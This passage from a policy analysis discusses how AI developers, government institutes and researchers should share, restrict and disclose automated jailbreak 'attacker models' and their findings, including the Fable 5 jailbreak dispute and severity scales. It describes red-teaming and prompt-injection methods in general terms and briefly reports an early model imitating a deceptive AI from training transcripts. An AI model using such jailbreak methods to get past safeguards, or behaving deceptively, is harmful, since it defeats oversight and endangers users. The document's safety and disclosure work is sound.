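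Government testers are the next group to consider. Under voluntary agreements, Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so the testers could develop an attack on a less protected model and then adapt it to more protected ones. Anthropic also gave them the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests that the safeguards were meant to block. The institutes supplied their own automated attacker, which they used to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. OpenAI has given UK AISI similar access, including unreleased safeguards and models with some protections removed.

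This is a sensible division of labour, because the company doesn't have to share its attacker and doesn't set the tests its own safeguards must pass. But a list of known weaknesses and a model without safeguards would be very valuable to a thief, so the institutes need security as good as the company's.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its attacker model to vetted customers. The nearest precedent is the vetted access both companies offer to models that are good at hacking software.

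A developer can also publish how it trained an attacker and keep the result. Padmakumar and colleagues describe NVIDIA's method in detail, down to the reward values and software versions, but don't appear to have released the trained weights. How much this holds back depends on the cost of repeating the work. For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues gave each training run 16 high-end chips for at most 48 hours:

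16 × 48 = 768 chip-hours

If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, training an attacker and a defender together costs about $2,300, not counting the many trial runs needed to find good settings. A small company or a criminal group could afford this. Keeping a small academic attacker's weights secret therefore gives much less protection than keeping GPT-Red's secret, because GPT-Red took far more computing power to train.

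Finally, some academic attackers are already open. They are small models, and anyone can download them.

### How companies check outsiders

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026) describes an early form of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that OpenAI began in February 2026 and now calls Daybreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes both cover software security rather than attacks on AI safeguards, so they are precedents for vetted access to an attacker model, not examples of it.

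Individuals can apply only for OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse fewer security tasks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they have to pass a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer checks. Since 1 October 2026, they have also needed a physical security key. OpenAI can withdraw access from anyone who stops using one, and that person then has to verify their identity again.

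The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations. OpenAI's most restricted hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and requests sent directly from a customer's software must come from a network address on an approved list. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what they plan to do, how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and the risks. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved organisations can't pass access on to their own customers. If an organisation breaks the rules and a third party makes a claim as a result, it must pay under OpenAI's terms, without the usual limit on its liability.

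Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks and checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on software and networks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
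| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a physical ID document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, it must also prove that it does red-team work, for example with its testers' professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

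After approving customers for the programme, Anthropic generally keeps their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. If a Red Team customer on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within it.

These checks would keep out most casual criminals, but they are much better at establishing who someone is than at predicting what that person will do. For several of the security requirements, including background checks on staff, applicants only have to say that they comply. The checks can also fail, as when OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue users affected, and asked them to reapply. And the Mythos Preview case showed that someone who works for a contractor may get access without applying.

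Attacker models would make consent a problem, which these programmes mostly avoid because a company can give permission for a test of its own network. Suppose a travel agency has built an assistant on Claude and wants to test it with an attacker model. A jailbreak that works on the assistant may work for everyone who uses Claude, and the agency can't give permission on their behalf. A vetted-access programme for attacker models should therefore ask for consent from whoever made the underlying model, as well as from the company using it.

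### The case for wide release

The people who could benefit most from a strong attacker are often those least able to build one. A start-up with ten employees can't train anything like GPT-Red, but its product may read thousands of people's emails. Independent researchers can't train one either, and current vetting rules would exclude many of them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its access tiers for more offensive work. One of Anthropic's routes for small testing firms requires a business at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a doctoral student working alone on jailbreaks wouldn't qualify.

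Open tools have also served software security well. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out that free hacking tools are already online and are critical for imitating real attackers. NTIA also argues that when model weights are widely available, more people can look for weaknesses, and outside auditors can check a developer's own safety tests.

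Small developers may not need the strongest attacker, though. In the AdvGame experiment, an attacker that never learned to jailbreak gave a poorly defended model most of the benefit. The small attackers already open are probably enough for a developer's first round of repairs.

A second argument for release is that it would let outsiders check OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but only OpenAI can run that test, so a customer choosing between Sol and a rival's model has to trust OpenAI's figure. According to The Next Web, GPT-Red is weak at long, back-and-forth attacks and at hiding instructions in images, so even an honestly reported score does not cover every kind of attack.

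This is a good reason to want outside tests, but a weaker reason to release GPT-Red. OpenAI trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so an outsider who repeated the test would learn whether OpenAI had reported the number correctly, but little about how Sol handles other attackers. It would be more useful to test Sol with an attacker that OpenAI had never trained against. For that, the outsider needs its own attacker and has to keep it from OpenAI, which could otherwise train on it. The automated system that the government institutes built is closer to what buyers need than a copy of GPT-Red would be.

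Until such tests exist, a company that keeps its attacker secret can at least limit its claim to that attacker, and say "Sol resists GPT-Red" instead of "Sol is robust." The broader claim covers all attackers, and nobody outside the company has the means to check it.

### The case against

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

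A developer also can't put lasting limits on an open attacker. It might train the model to attack only systems that the user has permission to test, but Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. The developer couldn't see who was using the model or close anyone's account either.

The comparison with free hacking tools is also weaker than it looks. Many of those tools exploit known flaws, so a careful company can protect itself by installing patches. An attacker model searches for new flaws in the system it is used against. Developers may need to train a new model to fix some of them, and every business using the old model then has to switch, which many will be slow to do and some will never do.

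### An open target that nobody can fix

The hardest case is a target with open weights. Anyone can practise attacks on it in private for as long as they like, and the developer can't repair the copies already in use.

The added risk from releasing an attacker model openly depends on who is being harmed. A criminal who wants dangerous advice from an open model can already train it to stop refusing, so an attacker model would give him almost no extra help.

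But suppose 10,000 businesses use the same open model to read their customers' emails. The criminal can't retrain their copies, so he has to use prompt injection, and a good attacker model would help him a lot. It would also help the businesses, which can't change the original model but can put filters around it, restrict what it can do, or replace it. The outcome depends on how many businesses take these steps.

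Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Say that without an open attacker, criminals would break into 5% of these businesses. If someone releases one, they break into 50% of the businesses that do nothing and 2% of those that use the attacker to find and repair their weak points. If *r* is the share that make repairs, the release does more good than harm only when:

0.50 × (1 − *r*) + 0.02 × *r* < 0.05

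This requires *r* to be above about 94%, which is hopeless. Now suppose criminals already have an attacker nearly as good and would break into 40% of the businesses anyway. Replacing 0.05 with 0.40 lowers the required share to about 21%, which seems achievable.

The case for open release depends mainly on what criminals already have. It is fairly strong for a small attacker model that anyone could train for a few thousand dollars, and very weak for something like GPT-Red.

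The best time to test an open model with a strong attacker is before its developer releases the weights, because later repairs won't reach every copy. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing open models in stages, starting with partial access, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. A developer could have a strong attacker test the model during the partial-access stage. Developers of open models are therefore some of the best candidates for outside access to an attacker, even though they are also the most committed to releasing their work openly.

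Developers don't need an attacker model's weights to test their own model against it. Someone else could run the attacker and send them the results. Software security has precedents for this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI provides its red-teaming model to businesses as a managed service because of the risk of misuse. Anthropic lets approved security firms run a similar service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the customer gets only a finished report, without writing to the model or seeing its raw output.

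A service like this would give small developers most of the benefit of a strong attacker with much less risk of losing control of it. But the service's reports would have to include some working attacks to be useful, and those attacks would still need careful handling. Developers would also have to hand over unreleased models, which they may refuse to do if a competitor runs the service. A Chinese company, for example, is unlikely to send its next model to OpenAI for inspection. Government institutes or independent non-profits could run the service instead, though some developers would not trust a foreign government either.

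### What researchers say when they publish

Academic researchers make the same choice on a smaller scale each time they publish a method. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods can serve attackers as well as defenders, but believe that, on balance, access to them helps developers make models less vulnerable. They also hope to find out whether people can explore a wider range of a model's behaviour using an attacker model, which can be tested only if someone outside the laboratory has one.

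Paulus and colleagues are more cautious about the attacker that AdvGame produces. They advise keeping its weights, its attacks and its training records "in controlled settings for authorized testing and iteration". Yet they published the code for the whole method, so following the advice is voluntary. The code lets other researchers check the results and train safer models, but it also lets someone train a new attacker outside any controlled setting. It may be impossible to publish the defence properly while withholding the attacker, because AdvGame can't train one without the other.

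ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for leading conferences on language technology, gives authors a checklist that suggests precautions for risky work, such as restricting who can get a model, publishing defences along with attacks, and monitoring for misuse. The NVIDIA paper includes a completed checklist of this kind. The answer to whether the paper discusses potential risks is yes, with a reference to a short ethics statement that proposes no limits on who may use the method.

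A checklist helps by making authors consider the risks, but an author can complete it honestly and still release anything. It would be more useful to ask authors how their attacker compares with those already publicly available, since that largely determines how much harm a release could do. An attacker no better than existing ones needs little protection, but one that breaks targets the others can't should probably go to a few vetted researchers first.

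### What the law requires

EU law has the clearest requirement that developers attack their own models. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by running and documenting adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks they find. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Releasing such a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer.

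OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a more detailed, voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to build safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators, and they promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their models. The code therefore gives outsiders access to the target model, as Anthropic did for the government institutes, but it doesn't require a company to share its attacker model, or even to build one, since human testers could do the work.

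The US has no federal law requiring developers to test their models in this way, and CAISI's work with Anthropic is voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report how far they used outside evaluators. These disclosures reveal when a company does very little testing, but the law doesn't require any particular test. The UK has no equivalent law, and UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation.

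None of these rules restricts attacker models as such. The EU's threshold would miss most of them, because it measures computing power and not skill at attacking. A chip of the type used for AdvGame performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a full training run takes no more than:

768 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.8 × 10^21

That is about 1/3,600 of the threshold. The original training of the small model that AdvGame started from counts too, but it is also below the threshold.

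Ordinary criminal law applies to some uses. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program for hacking if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it likely. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for such crimes, if they intend that use. The main US hacking law punishes unauthorised access to computers rather than possession of the tools. Someone who uses an attacker model to steal files through a company's assistant is probably breaking the law in all three places. It is less clear that these laws cover someone who uses one to get dangerous advice from a chatbot, because that person may be authorised to use the chatbot.

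A researcher who released a small attacker model for honest testing would therefore probably not break any law, however effective the model was. If OpenAI released GPT-Red in Europe, the AI Act's testing duties would presumably apply, but only because GPT-Red began as a very large general model.

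## What should be done with the attacks it finds?

A developer should decide how to handle the attacks an attacker model finds before first running it, because one run can produce thousands of them. Limits on who can use the model don't cover the attacks it has already found.

### One finding, step by step

Suppose an attacker model runs overnight against a company's assistant, and its judge reports 4,000 successes. Staff can't read them all, so they sort the attacks by strategy and end up with 15 groups. Each group then goes through six steps:

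1. **Confirm it.** Staff rerun a few of the attacks against the product as customers get it, with every filter on, and an expert reads the answers. Because judges make so many mistakes, some groups will turn out to contain nothing.
2. **Rate its severity.** This decides which groups staff deal with first.
3. **Tell whoever can fix it.** That may include other companies if their models share the flaw.
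4. **Fix it.** Staff may change a classifier, retrain the model or restrict a feature.
5. **Test the fix.** Staff replay the old attacks and then let the attacker model look for new versions. Replaying isn't enough, since Anvil still got past a classifier that caught nearly all the old attacks. Staff should also count how many harmless requests the fix blocks.
6. **Decide what to publish.**

### What software companies do

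The software industry has a well-tested routine for handling security flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes CERT/CC, a centre that has taken reports since 1988, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. The time limit prevents a company from keeping a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

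Anthropic follows a similar policy for flaws that its AI finds in other people's software. It sets a 90-day deadline for flaws it reports before January 2027, when new timelines begin. It includes a possible patch when it has one, and it tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending many reports. The pacing does not apply to flaws that criminals are already exploiting. A pacing rule would suit attacker models too, because a small safety team that received 4,000 unsorted jailbreaks might fix none of them.

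Jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws. A good software patch removes the flaw and leaves everything else alone, but a stricter classifier usually blocks some harmless requests as well. If it wrongly blocks one more request in 1,000, a service with 10 million requests a day will turn away 10,000 more. The fix may also be incomplete. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Fixing an attack therefore has to mean making it rare or difficult to carry out.

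A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so a company that fixes it and publishes the details can expose the other companies' customers. Patched software normally stays patched, but a fixed jailbreak can return if a developer trains a new model and doesn't notice that it lacks the old one's resistance. Staff should keep every confirmed attack and replay it against each new version.

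### Anthropic's severity scale

In mid-2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted defenders access to its strongest hacking models. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores four things:

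- **Capability gain:** how much uplift the jailbreak gives an attacker.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak combines dangerously with another, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

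Two invented findings illustrate this. The narrow one gets a model to write an attack on a single old flaw in a web-shop program, which would save a competent hacker an afternoon. The universal one gets the same model to do almost any hacking task at an expert's level. Anthropic gives 4 as the top score for capability gain, and this example assumes the other three scores also run from 0 to 4.

| | Narrow finding | Universal finding |
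|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 (one flaw only) | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 (works first time) | 2 (takes skill and several tries) |
| Discoverability | 4 (already on a public forum) | 0 (only the developer knows it) |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

The totals are almost the same, although the universal finding is far more dangerous. Reviewers could raise the universal finding's level, but they couldn't lower the narrow one's. It would be better to score the two halves separately. Capability gain and breadth would determine how serious the jailbreak is (1 for the narrow finding and 8 for the universal one), and the other two factors would determine how quickly the developer has to act.

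Discoverability is especially hard to score for an attacker model's findings. The universal jailbreak scores 0 because the developer has kept it secret, but a rival or a criminal with a similar attacker model might find it in a day. The score should reflect how hard the attack is for both people and machines to find.

Other proposals add factors that Anthropic's scale leaves out. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would also rate depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. Resilient Cyber argues that a rating should depend on where the model is running, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less harm than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The argument draws on experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. US federal agencies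 used CVSS for years to set repair deadlines, but it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and the government has since replaced it for that purpose.

Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a programme for outsiders to report hacking jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing.

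### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic proposed the scale because of a dispute over a single jailbreak. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 and, for selected partners only, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials two days later about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called. The next day the government banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

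Officials considered the finding a threat to national security. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with ...". Albergotti also reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion when discussing the jailbreak.

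Anthropic's account is very different. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described a narrow jailbreak that had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

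Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed with the company. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable refused to review code for security problems but did repair the same code. The researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. She considers this ordinary defensive work and says the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

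Later tests supported Anthropic on the main point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. But it also says that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement didn't mention. All the other models Anthropic tried, at least eight, could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so few people could check either side.

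The jailbreak was probably minor. The government still had some reason to worry, because Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos, and a minor jailbreak might lead to a more serious one. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't exceed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic rated what the jailbreak had unlocked, while the government seems to have rated what the model could do if someone bypassed more of its safeguards.

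The models returned on 1 July. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a hole the government wants closed.

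The final repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often, although an older Claude model answers the blocked requests. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". This jailbreak gave attackers little or nothing new, so she may well be right that the repair did more harm than good.

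An agreed scale would have helped because both sides would have started by trying the technique on other companies' models. That might have taken a day, though it wouldn't necessarily have settled the argument. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added no capability and Anthropic's scale would rate it CJS-0. But officials could reasonably distrust a scale that one party to the dispute drafted afterwards and that supports that party's view.

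CNAS instead recommends a standing government process for CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. The rating would determine the response, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. Agreeing on these responses in advance is at least as important as the rating scale, because otherwise a government could accept a low rating and still shut the model down.

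### Is the reporting system broken?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and they argue that outsiders often have no safe way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines and that users should report them inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a reply. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, he got only an automatic response.

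OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But researchers have to be accepted first and sign agreements that bar them from discussing their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria the researchers can't see, and a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to grade them low.

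Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now:

- Limit secrecy agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and can warn governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the grading criteria, ideally with an independent appeal.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
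- Share jailbreaks and repairs with one another regularly.

Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over. It would grade each report, tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, allow a limited period for repairs, and then help the researcher publish. It would also publish how often researchers break each model and how long repairs take. An early step is FLARE-AI, a tool that academic researchers released in July 2026 to send reports about AI into CERT/CC's process.

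Most of this is sensible and would take little effort. The secrecy rules guard against the terrible harm a leaked biological jailbreak could do, but that doesn't require silence about a flaw after every affected company has fixed it. People have already made a similar argument about software flaws, with some success. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the rules on what Glasswing partners could share after pressure from lawmakers and others. A clearinghouse would be riskier because it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model in one place, so it would need security as good as that of the companies it serves.

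The proposals mainly cover reports from outsiders, but an attacker model's findings start inside the company. No outside researcher will publish them if the company is slow to act, so it can keep them secret indefinitely. The clearinghouse's statistics would be much more useful if companies also had to report how many attacks their own attacker models found, how severe they were and how long each repair took.

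### What to publish

Researchers and companies currently publish anything from complete attacks to nothing at all:

| What they publish | Example | What others can check | What a misuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attacks | The 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released | Whether the attacks work, on any model | Ready-made attacks, until developers fix the flaws |
| Redacted attacks | The Microsoft paper on AdvGRPO | Whether the attacks look realistic, but not whether they work | The general strategy, which a skilled person may be able to reconstruct |
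| Success rates only | OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 | Almost nothing, except whether the company's own figures improve | A hint about which models and defences are weakest |
| Nothing | Anthropic's nuclear tests | Nothing | Nothing |

The main problem with publishing only success rates is that outsiders can't check the judge. The researchers found the false successes in *A Coin Flip for Safety* only because they had the actual answers.

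Redaction is a reasonable compromise for academic work. Bullwinkel and colleagues publish their method and success rates in full, but remove parts of their example attacks and release no new dataset. This protects people from the attacks in the paper, though anyone with enough computing power could use the method to produce more.

For the most dangerous subjects, it can be right not to publish the findings. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which says the company doesn't publish results from the US government's tests of its models for nuclear risks. The agency that runs the tests gives even Anthropic only general results and guidance. The public then has to trust the agency, which is easier to accept than trusting a company's tests of its own product.

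Published transcripts can also affect models that later train on them. According to the same report, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in transcripts that Anthropic had published from an earlier experiment, probably because it had trained on them. Anthropic now puts markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out of training data. Anyone who publishes an attacker model's transcripts should mark them too.

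A forum post, *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, suggests a way to prove publicly that an attack works without releasing anything harmful. A company would name a harmless output that its model must never produce, such as a story about Victorian England, and outsiders would try to make the model produce it and publish the result if they succeeded. The post acknowledges that a company could cheat by adding a filter for that subject. Success on a harmless target also wouldn't prove that the same attack works on a biological weapons classifier, which may be much stronger.

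For most findings, a developer could wait until the fix has passed its tests, then publish the general strategy, the severity and the number of successes that experts confirmed. It could give the full attacks to a few vetted researchers, who would regrade a sample and publish how often they agreed with the original grades. Full public release makes sense only for attacks that are harmless or no longer work anywhere. That rules out most attacks on open-weights models, because old copies remain in use.

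### Must a developer tell a rival?

Suppose OpenAI ran GPT-Red against a competitor's model and found a universal jailbreak. Telling the competitor would be a very small burden on OpenAI and could prevent serious harm to people who have no say in the companies' rivalry. Anthropic's former disclosure programme told researchers who found a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them. A company would find it hard to justify a lower standard for its own attacker.

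The best objection to a duty to report is that it might discourage companies from testing their rivals' models, since a company that never tests them has nothing to report. Such testing may already break the rivals' terms of use. A report could also reveal how the attacker works, and a rival might suspect it was meant to embarrass the company or waste its staff's time.

These problems are a reason to keep the duty narrow. It could apply only to severe jailbreaks that a developer has confirmed, and companies could promise not to punish competitors who test in good faith and report privately. The developer would have to send enough for the rival to reproduce the flaw, usually a few working attacks, but wouldn't have to reveal how it trained the attacker. It could send minor findings in occasional batches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have a channel for this through the Frontier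 Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. How much they use it isn't public.

The rival should normally hear about an attack before the government does, or at the same time. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic says it had to respond to an ultimatum before officials had explained the threat. A developer that receives the details and a deadline can at least test the claim and start on a fix.

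If the rival's model has open weights, the companies that host copies of it need to know too, and they need a filter they can install before anyone publishes the flaw.
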